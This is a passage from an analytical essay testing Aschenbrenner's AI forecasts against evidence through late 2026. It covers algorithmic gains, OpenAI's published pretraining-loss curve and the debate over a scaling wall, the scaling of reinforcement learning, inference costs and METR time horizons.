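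Matching an existing model is also easier than building a better one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute, but only because the teacher already existed. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability, but it doesn't show how to reach a higher one, which the second jump requires.

Anson Ho himself doubts that better algorithms alone can explain a tenfold gain each year. At that rate, the gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would be about a millionfold, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. He suspects that much of the gain comes from better data, including synthetic text.

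His figure can't simply replace Aschenbrenner's 0.5 OOMs either, because it includes gains that Aschenbrenner counts as unhobbling. For base models alone, the public evidence is consistent with 1 to 2 OOMs of algorithmic gains by the end of 2027. With 2.0 to 2.3 OOMs of physical compute, the total is 3 to 4.3, a little less than the 4.5 to 6 that Aschenbrenner counted for the first jump.

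## Did pretraining hit a wall?

Extra effective compute matters only if pretraining keeps turning it into better base models. In late 2024, many people in the field began to doubt that it did. Loss measurements that OpenAI published two years later show that its base models stalled for most of the period between early 2023 and early 2026, then improved quickly. The stall looks more like a problem at OpenAI than a limit of pretraining.

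"Hitting a wall" can mean that loss no longer falls as the scaling laws predict when developers add compute, or that loss keeps falling but the models stop becoming noticeably more useful. Press coverage of the 2024 slowdown rarely distinguished between the two, although each requires different evidence.

### The case for a wall

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that the newest large models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were improving on their predecessors by less than the companies had hoped. Headlines declared scaling dead, according to the publication Transformer. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and previously one of the strongest believers in scaling, said that the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. At the NeurIPS conference that December, he predicted that pretraining as then practised would end because computing power was growing but the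 supply of training data from the internet was not.

By January 2025, the idea of a pretraining wall had reached policy research. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws being drafted were based on the assumption that more pretraining was the path to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning instead.

Sutskever's argument was about data, and on current estimates the supply of text was not yet a binding limit in 2024. The reports of disappointing training runs were harder to dismiss, and in February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which seemed to confirm them. It had roughly ten times GPT-4's training compute. In its launch figures, OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, its standard model at the time, and o3-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering.

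| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA: graduate-level science questions | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024: school mathematics contest | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fix faults in real software | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond: paid freelance programming jobs | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| SimpleQA: recall obscure facts | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

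METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. The time horizon was about 5 minutes for the original GPT-4, 9 minutes for GPT-4o, and 30 to 40 minutes for GPT-4.5. Two reasoning models that OpenAI released two months after GPT-4.5, o4-mini and o3, reached 78 and 92 minutes.

Sceptics could point to the last column of the table. GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much per output token as GPT-4o, and a small, cheap model easily beat it at mathematics and fixing software. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he thought OpenAI also considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. He called this "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view. A few months later, xAI's Grok 4 used more pretraining data than any earlier model, according to Transformer, but was not markedly better than smaller rivals.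 Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University suspected that xAI had spent more money to make up for weaker algorithms.

The first two columns support a more favourable reading. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test. It scored 24 points higher on obscure facts, as we would expect of a larger model given Li's experiments. Ten times the compute is only 1 OOM, whereas going from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 1.8 OOMs, so people were judging a little over half a step in the GPT series as a whole one. The comparison with o3-mini isn't a test of pretraining, because o3-mini had a kind of post-training that GPT-4.5 lacked.

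GPT-4.5 was therefore a commercial disappointment, but it is weak evidence that pretraining had hit a wall. Its results show that in early 2025 a company could get more improvement by training a modest base model to reason than by building a bigger one. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, drew that conclusion at the time. He wrote that pretraining wasn't dead and would become competitive again once the returns from reasoning slowed to the same rate.

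### What OpenAI measured

Companies had stopped publishing the loss of the leading base models, so neither side had the most relevant number. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released it for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as training a program to compress a very large body of data, and most other techniques as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence. Pachocki proposed that companies use the measure to agree on limits to the pace of development.

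The test set is a fixed collection of OpenAI's internal source code, which the company kept out of training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the levels that Pachocki singled out. The third column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct next tokens.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability | What came with it, according to Pachocki |
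|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | over 45% | large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | unknown, but he expects it to change the field |

GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). GPT-4.5 scored about as well as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. The blog concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

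GPT-4.5's loss was well below GPT-4's, so additional compute was still lowering loss at OpenAI in early 2025, when talk of a wall was at its height. OpenAI then went back to base models that predicted text about as well as GPT-4, because they were cheaper to run and to train further. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the data as confirmation that pretraining had merely become boring compared with reinforcement learning. That is right about the method, but the base models in OpenAI's main products did plateau for almost three years.

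### Seven times faster

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's analysis of the numbers, appeared two days after Pachocki's post. It plots each model's loss against its release date and fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model, whose loss continues the decline.

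At those rates, the loss fell by about 0.12 in nine months of 2026, more than it had over the previous three years. Under scaling laws, steady growth in effective compute should instead lower the loss by a little less each year.

But the slow rate of 0.022 is an average over two very different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5, released in 2022, and GPT-4, released in March 2023. That is a rate of 0.08 to 0.28 a year, depending on which version of GPT-3.5 one counts from. Then the main models hardly improved until 2026. The recent rate of 0.156 is therefore far above the average since 2022, but it may be no higher than OpenAI's rate when it last scaled up its main model.

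The total fall in loss since GPT-4 isn't surprising either. Some of the loss on this code is unavoidable, but nobody knows how much. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, the avoidable part falls as C^−0.178 when a developer divides compute (C) well between parameters and text. That exponent comes from different text, so the following figures only illustrate how much effective compute would have to grow to lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76.

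| Unavoidable loss | Avoidable loss, GPT-4 | Avoidable loss, model at 0.76 | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 4× |
| 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 7× |
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 41× |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 124× |

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra had 45 times GPT-4's physical compute. Even the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress, Patel and Han's 1.57× a year, would add another factor of 5 by late 2026, for a combined increase of more than 200 times. Every row of the table is within that total. OpenAI's base models have improved no more since 2023 than the growth in inputs would suggest, but the timing still needs explaining, because almost all of the improvement came at the end.

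### Breakthrough or backlog?

The most dramatic explanation for the acceleration is that AI systems have begun to speed up the research that produces their successors. Pachocki considers something like this conceivable from 2027. He compares it with mathematics, where solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. But he was writing about future advances, and the acceleration began in early 2026, before OpenAI had that model.

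Replying to METR's analysis in *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. The bend in METR's chart coincides with a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements, and then used the computing capacity it had built up for a series of larger runs. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 leave enough time for another large run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

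Press reports from December 2025 fit this story. They said that a new OpenAI pretraining method, codenamed Shallotpeat, had run into difficulties, and that OpenAI was refining it into a model codenamed Garlic and using the lessons to start on a bigger one. GPT-4.5 fits the story less well, because it was a successful scale-up as measured by loss and came out in the middle of the two supposedly lost years. OpenAI still lacked a model with GPT-4.5's loss that was cheap enough to serve to millions of people and to train further with reinforcement learning. The large server racks that arrived in 2025 and 2026 removed much of that obstacle, which also favours a one-time catch-up.

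Better training text could also explain some of the fall. Raschka lists the share of code in the training mix among the unglamorous choices that still bring gains. A model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better, even if it has learned little about anything else. Programming became one of the main uses of these models between 2023 and 2026, so OpenAI had good reason to add more code.

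Finally, Toby Ord suspects that the bend might come from the measurement, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. The blog doubts that this explains the shape but raises a related problem with tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its figures may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. A model as good as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91, so an uncorrected change would hide progress made in 2024 and exaggerate the plateau. It would not create a steep decline in 2026 unless OpenAI changed something again that year.

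The explanation that needs the fewest new assumptions is that better hardware and working methods released a backlog. It also accounts for both the flat years and the steep one, whereas AI speeding up research accounts only for the steep one.

### What would settle it?

Raschka asks for the same losses plotted against training compute, which is the most useful missing chart. If OpenAI had simply resumed scaling, the 2026 models' losses would be roughly those expected from GPT-4's scaling curve and three years of ordinary algorithmic progress. If AI had transformed the research, the losses would be well below that. OpenAI could also train small models of equal size with its methods from 2023, 2025 and 2026. This constant-compute comparison, which Davidson asked companies to publish, would show whether the methods improved steadily or suddenly.

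A simpler test is to measure the loss on several kinds of text, because a change in the training mix should lower it much more on code than on novels or legal documents. It would also help to know when OpenAI finished pretraining each model. METR had to use release dates, which can come long after pretraining ends (about seven months for GPT-4). If the 2026 improvements took 15 months instead of nine, the recent rate would fall from 0.156 to about 0.09 a year, which is four times the earlier rate instead of seven.

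The pace of the decline in 2027 will also help us tell the explanations apart. A company can clear a backlog only once, so if gw is right, the decline should slow. If research itself has become faster, the decline should stay steep or get steeper.

### Anthropic's curve

Data from a second company can help, because troubles inside OpenAI would not make a rival speed up at the same time. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published its own loss curve in response to Pachocki. The author was Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows the two companies' curves side by side, and loss falls over time in both.

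This counts against a general wall. Each company uses its own test data, so we can compare the shapes of their curves but not the levels. If both curves bend in early 2026, that would suggest a shared cause, such as new hardware or help from AI coding tools. If Anthropic's curve bends at a different time or declines steadily, that would support gw's explanation that the problem was specific to OpenAI.

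Finished models from different companies did accelerate at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, reports progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company accelerated once, but because they took turns in the lead, the industry seemed to speed up twice. These accelerations include the effects of post-training, so they can't show when either company's base models improved. They do show that a company's sudden acceleration can be a single step that its rivals take earlier or later.

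### What is a lower loss worth?

Nobody has a reliable way to convert loss into abilities. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's table of milestones was compiled after the fact from a handful of models. Several releases can also share one base model, so 13 data points may represent fewer than 13 pretraining runs.

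Post-training further weakens the link between pretraining loss and capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A flat loss curve is therefore not evidence that a company's products have stopped improving.

Even for base models, researchers disagree about how predictably lower loss translates into better performance on particular tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes this relationship as far more complex than the one between compute and loss, and reports that a neural network trained on past results forecasts task performance better than a fixed formula. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) are more optimistic. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they predicted benchmark scores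 directly from the training budget. A simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy well on several popular benchmarks and extrapolated better than the usual method of predicting loss first.

That result holds for a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, though, and the leading developers have changed that ratio repeatedly. On multiple-choice tests, a model's score also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, and those for the wrong options are hard to infer from average loss on ordinary text.

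The size of a drop in loss can also mislead. The team that built GPT-4.5 preferred loss to benchmarks because, according to a summary by Weights & Biases, small reductions in loss can bring disproportionately large changes in what a model does. Pachocki makes a similar point about the unknown minimum. In the table of unavoidable losses above, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes a ninth of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.20, but more than half if it is 0.65. Depending on the minimum, this drop could therefore be a routine upgrade or the largest improvement in the series.

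The next test of his milestones may come soon. OpenAI would go from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 window in five or six months at METR's recent rate, or in about three years at the earlier rate.

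## How much came from turning chatbots into reasoning agents?

OpenAI's main base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and late 2025, so nearly all the gains in its products in that time came from what Aschenbrenner called unhobbling. Among open-weight models, unhobbling accounts for roughly half of the progress since early 2025. But much of the gain came from increasing a tiny reinforcement-learning budget to a large one, which developers can do only once.

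### Teaching a base model to answer

A base model continues text. If a user asks it a question, it may answer or it may write five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. OpenAI addressed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which it used for InstructGPT in 2022 and then for ChatGPT. The model first learns to imitate good answers written by people. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Finally, the model writes new answers, the second network scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

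According to Situational Awareness, human raters liked a small model trained this way as much as an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. That multiplier measures how useful people found the answers, not the model's ability to solve hard problems. On multiple-choice exams, GPT-4's base model did about as well as the finished model.

Chain of thought, which became popular in 2022, made models better at hard problems. A transformer does about the same amount of computation for every token, however difficult the question, so a model that has to answer immediately can do very little computation first. If it writes out its steps, it gets another pass through the network for each token and can use its earlier results. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write down 340 and 68 and then only has to add them. Aschenbrenner estimated that this was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in effective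 compute on mathematics and reasoning. But the models of 2024 couldn't reason this way for long, because they got stuck or lost track of what they were doing.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to notice their errors, make plans and search for solutions. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, three months later.

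The model learns by trial and error. It attempts the same problem many times, writing out its reasoning, and a program checks each final answer or runs the code the model wrote. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek's version, published with R1 in January 2025, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25, before some rescaling. Nobody has to show the model how to reason, because habits such as double-checking a result spread when attempts that include them succeed more often.

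If all 16 attempts fail, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs problems the model already solves occasionally, and a better base model can solve more problems at least occasionally.

By 2026 the method had worked better than many researchers had expected a year earlier. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) discussed the reasons with John Schulman (an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines), Beren Millidge (Zyphra) and Charlie O'Neill (Baseten). According to 张's Chinese summary of the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Millidge credited much of this success to mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which developers train the model on large amounts of synthetic reasoning text. He estimated that this stage takes the model 80% of the way to the final result.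 If he is right, much of what people credit to reinforcement learning comes from ordinary next-token training on better text.

O'Neill described progress on single tasks as abrupt, with a model's success rate jumping from 0.5% to 90%. Such jumps look like steady improvement when averaged over dozens of tasks. Schulman said this training also makes models less varied as writers, so they reuse the same plots and character names.

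### From answers to work

An agent is a model connected to tools by a program called a harness, or scaffolding. The model writes a command, for instance to run a set of software tests. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses its next step. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished. Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it.

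A harness can make a large difference even without further training. GPT-4 solved about 2% of SWE-bench problems on its own, but 14% to 23% with the harness of Devin, an early coding agent. Developers later trained models inside such harnesses, so the models learned from experience which commands worked.

Longer jobs also need a larger context window, which is the amount of text a model can consider at once. GPT-3 could handle about 2,000 tokens, GPT-4 32,000 and Gemini 1.5 Pro over a million. Aschenbrenner put human thought at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, 32,000 tokens is a little over five hours of thinking and a million is about four working weeks. When a job outgrows the window, the harness can summarise earlier work or have the model keep notes in files.

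The table compares Aschenbrenner's 2024 list of what models lacked with the position at the end of 2026.

| Missing in 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Thinking before answering | Standard in leading models |
| Using a computer | Agents run programs, browse the web and operate other software |
| Working alone on long tasks | Agents work for hours, most reliably where a program can check the result |
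| Knowing the user's background and work | Partly solved, because agents can search files and messages but have to do so again for each job |
| Long-term memory | Workarounds such as saved notes, but no lasting learning from experience |

Memory is the largest gap on the list. A person gets better at a project after a month of working on it, but a model's parameters stay the same even after it finishes a hundred tasks for a company. O'Neill described a partial solution at the coding tool company Cursor. Every five hours, Cursor tests an updated version of its Composer model on an internal benchmark and releases it if it has improved.

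Frequent small updates for a single company or task work less well. After hundreds of them, O'Neill said, models trained on examples or on another model's output begin to lose general abilities. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters much less, so it preserves those abilities better but can add little new knowledge. As a result, although an agent can look up what happened last month, it can't build up skill the way an employee does.

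Schulman and Millidge also named a weakness that Aschenbrenner did not list. Schulman said models' judgement still holds them back in research and engineering, so each new release impresses people at first, then begins to seem dull. Millidge doubted whether a model could go on for long setting itself goals, pursuing them and judging the results without going off course.

### How much did models improve at equal loss?

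The clearest evidence of how much reasoning added is still the comparison between GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but ECI scores 22 points apart, according to Lorica. A table from Epoch AI gives o3 a slightly lower score, which would make the gap 20 points. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by about 6 points a year, so either gap equals more than three years of progress at that rate, though OpenAI released the two models 11 months apart.

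Kaplan makes the same point more generally. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), he writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised ECI scores but barely changed loss.

However, the 20-odd points reflect more than reinforcement learning. The model o3 also writes far more text before it answers, so part of the gain comes from using more computation for each answer.

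Vladimir Ivanov tested a larger set of models in November 2026. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took every open-weight reasoning model with both an ECI score and an available base model, apart from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too big for the computer. That left 19 models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text published after all the models' training data ended, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a formula of this form:

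ECI = constant + p × (base model's loss) + q × (release date)

The coefficient q, the yearly improvement among models whose base models predict text equally well, was 6.9 ECI points (95% interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so q was 52% of that rate (35% to 75%).

The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text or miscellaneous documents instead of code. This offers some reassurance about OpenAI's loss curve, which is based only on code, although Ivanov tested other companies' models.

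The release date captures everything that changed over time apart from loss, so the 52% includes more than better post-training. Schulman said many open-weight developers train on the output of Anthropic's Claude. A small developer can improve its models that way without inventing anything, but a company at the frontier can't. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models. At OpenAI, loss hardly moved until late 2025, so the share must have been much higher than half until then, and it has probably been lower since.

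### Did progress accelerate in 2024?

If reasoning models added a new source of progress, capability scores should have started rising faster when those models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems.

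The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a fixed date. A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as any simpler curve that is a special case of it, so they tested the curves on data not used for fitting. They fitted each curve to early data only, compared its predictions with the next six months of results, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the process.

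A single straight line predicted poorly on three of the four measures. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models worked best across those three. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data can't show whether growth will stay at the new rate or keep speeding up.

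Only WeirdML showed no sign of acceleration. Its rules allow a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on training for such conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change in pace would be hard to detect. The other three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Nobody has shown a comparable acceleration in fields such as legal advice or historical research.

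The dates don't line up exactly either. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. The fit depends on a few record-setting models, so it could easily be off by several months. Labs may also have used some reinforcement learning before o1-preview. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was so good at programming that some observers suspected Anthropic had already trained it this way.

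### One acceleration or two?

Anthropic's rate of improvement on the ECI doubled in late 2025, about a year after OpenAI's did. Many people attributed this to AI coding agents speeding up AI research. nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. Nobody had attributed OpenAI's earlier acceleration to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak to help much. And if the whole field had doubled its speed twice, it would now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but it isn't.

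Anthropic was already improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company's bend, so a doubling of each company's pace would also explain how Anthropic caught up.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, offers another reading based on a METR chart that includes some of Anthropic's unreleased models. The LessWrong user had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the chart without its trend lines and with different subsets of models. In dprkay's view, a sizeable jump came with Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, followed by a moderate acceleration as the company used it internally. The data fit a jump plus a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had already argued against a jump alone.

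The two accounts imply different forecasts. The gain from a late start on reinforcement learning would happen only once. A jump from a larger model would be ordinary scaling, which Anthropic could repeat with enough compute, and help from AI with research could keep growing. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. That favours nostalgebraist's explanation for the bend in 2025, when AI agents were weaker than they are now, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from AI in 2026.

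### Can developers repeat the gain?

In October 2025, Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning scales very badly. His main evidence was two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot the model's score on the AIME mathematics contest against reinforcement-learning compute and against test-time compute. Each chart covers about a hundredfold range of compute.

| Increase in compute | Change in AIME score |
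|---|---|
| 100× more test-time compute | about 20% to 80% |
| 100× more reinforcement learning | about 33% to 66% |

The second line is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take twice as many orders of magnitude of compute, a 10,000-fold increase. In a later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3, the score similarly rose from 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased by about four orders of magnitude.

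Percentages measure progress poorly near 0% and 100%, and an S-shaped curve is more realistic than a straight line. If we instead use the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, the first chart implies about 11,000 times more compute and the later one about 4,500 times. This objection therefore does not refute Ord's figure, at least for one contest and one company.

Ord also estimated what it would take to match a full step in the GPT series, which used to need about 100 times more pretraining compute. He equated that step with 1,000 times more test-time compute, and therefore a million times more compute for reinforcement learning. But on Aschenbrenner's reading of the Hex experiment, 100 times more training compute is worth only about 250 times more test-time compute. That would lower Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning from a million times more compute to about 63,000 times, which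 is still an enormous increase.

Developers could afford the early growth in reinforcement learning because they started with almost none. The table shows how each tenfold increase affects the cost of the whole training run.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.09× |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8× |
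| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5× |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2× |

According to a chart from xAI, Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. Ord concluded that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close behind, and that gains that take little compute would end after perhaps one more tenfold increase. An independent forecaster reached a similar view about time horizons. Once reinforcement learning has caught up with pretraining, the boost may turn out to have moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

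Ord attributes the poor scaling to how little a model learns from each attempt. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he calculates that one token of pretraining text can reveal at most about 16 bits of information, because the model must pick it from 50,000 to 100,000 possibilities. A good model can already predict most of that, which leaves about 1.2 bits per token at a loss of 0.8. A checked answer gives at most one bit, right or wrong, for an attempt that may run to 10,000 tokens, which is roughly a ten-thousandth as much information per token.

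One reader replied that a constant disadvantage can't explain a shallow slope. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times more compute for the same information, its curve would shift sideways on a logarithmic chart but would be just as steep. The curve would flatten only if the amount the model learns from each attempt fell faster during training than it does in pretraining, which the reader thought possible but far from certain. Ord's slope therefore rests on OpenAI's charts, and the information argument adds little support.

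Millidge's account of why the training works suggests a different reply, that a small amount of relevant information can be worth more than a large amount of irrelevant detail. A model learning to imitate written reasoning has to match every token, including many that don't matter, and this noise obscures the useful part. The single bit from a checked answer concerns only what the developer wants to improve.

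Ord's calculation also assumes a fixed training method. Developers can improve the method, write better problems, or start from a better base model that solves more of them. Starting from a better base model seems especially important. Millidge said that the gains from further training on the same base model eventually level off, which is why companies pretrain a new one.

The record since October 2025 doesn't settle the dispute. The best ECI score kept rising at about 14 points a year, although Ord had expected less progress from scaling. But he also assumed that pretraining had stalled, and it recovered at OpenAI in 2026. The move from almost no reinforcement learning to a great deal of it probably can't happen again, while smaller gains can continue with each new base model and each larger budget.

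### Does progress depend on rising running costs?

A company pays for training once but for test-time compute every time someone uses the model. In one early comparison that Ord examined, a reasoning model used chains of thought about 30 times as long as before. Training improved its answers even at the same length, but most of the gain came from the extra length. That 30-fold increase is about 1.5 of the 4 orders of magnitude of test-time compute that Aschenbrenner thought were available.

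If every advance needed another such increase in running costs, AI would soon cost more than the people it was meant to replace. Ord has argued that the hourly cost of some models is already close to human wages. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* uses the cost of running models on METR's tasks to argue the other side. A reader suggested testing whether running costs double faster than time horizons.

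The test works because people also charge more for longer jobs. Suppose an agent's time horizon grows from one hour to four. If the cost per task rises from $5 to $20, the agent still costs $5 per hour of human work replaced, and the trend is sustainable. If the cost per task rises to $80, the agent costs $20 per hour of human work replaced, four times as much as before, and a few more increases like that would make it uneconomic.

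More training can also reduce the thinking a model needs. In Ord's comparison, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to get the same score on SWE-bench and on GPQA Diamond. He takes this as evidence that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves performance only a little, since tripling the thinking would do as well. But for a company with millions of users, permanently cutting the tokens per answer by two-thirds saves a lot of money.

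Rising costs at the frontier are therefore more likely to delay the use of a new ability than to prevent it. By one estimate, the price of a fixed level of ability falls by about 90% a year. At that rate, an agent that costs 100 times too much for ordinary work becomes affordable in about two years. Such a delay matters for a forecast with a deadline, because a model might be able to do a research engineer's job by the end of 2027 but at a price few employers would pay.

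### Why did loss and capability scores change pace at different times?

The ECI began rising faster in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was flat. In 2026 the loss began falling four to ten times as fast, depending on how METR fits the trend, but neither the ECI nor METR's own Capability Index showed a matching change. This is puzzling if a better base model makes a better product.

On 5 December 2026, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a short research note. As Techkoll reports it, models differ in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use extra output tokens. Because the capability indexes let models write at length, a model can score higher by making better use of long reasoning even if its base model has barely improved. OpenAI's progress has relied on these two abilities to different degrees at different times.

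On this account, OpenAI's models of 2024 and 2025 improved mainly by learning to use long chains of thought, which raised their scores without affecting the loss. In 2026 their base models improved quickly. For the scores to keep rising steadily, gains from longer reasoning must have slowed at about the same time. Ord's argument gives a reason to expect this slowdown, because reinforcement learning was starting to require much more compute just as OpenAI's pretraining recovered. OpenAI may also have moved researchers and chips to whichever method was improving the models more, which would tend to keep overall progress steady.

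METR calls this only a possible explanation, and its notes get less review than its full reports. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept declining in earlier years. A company that improves both abilities side by side should have a smaller mismatch between its loss and its scores.

A direct test would be to run every OpenAI model since GPT-4 on the same benchmarks, once with a tight limit on output tokens and once with a generous one. If METR is right, scores under the tight limit should follow the loss curve, staying nearly flat until early 2026 and then rising steeply, while scores under the generous limit should start to climb in 2024. If scores under the tight limit also rose steadily from 2024, post-training must have improved more than the models' use of long reasoning, and the mismatch would need another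 explanation.

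## Has the second jump already happened?

The second jump has already happened by one measure, METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete. It has grown more since GPT-4 than it did between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Other measures are less clear because they have no score for GPT-2. No model has yet met Aschenbrenner's stricter standard, which is to do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. Models now write most of the code at leading laboratories and have proved famous theorems, but they still fall short when researchers give them a whole project.

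### From two seconds to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give models the same tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at half of the tasks that take people an hour, though it may finish them in minutes.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Relative to GPT-4 |
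|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | 1/150 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 minutes | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 144 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | about 480 |

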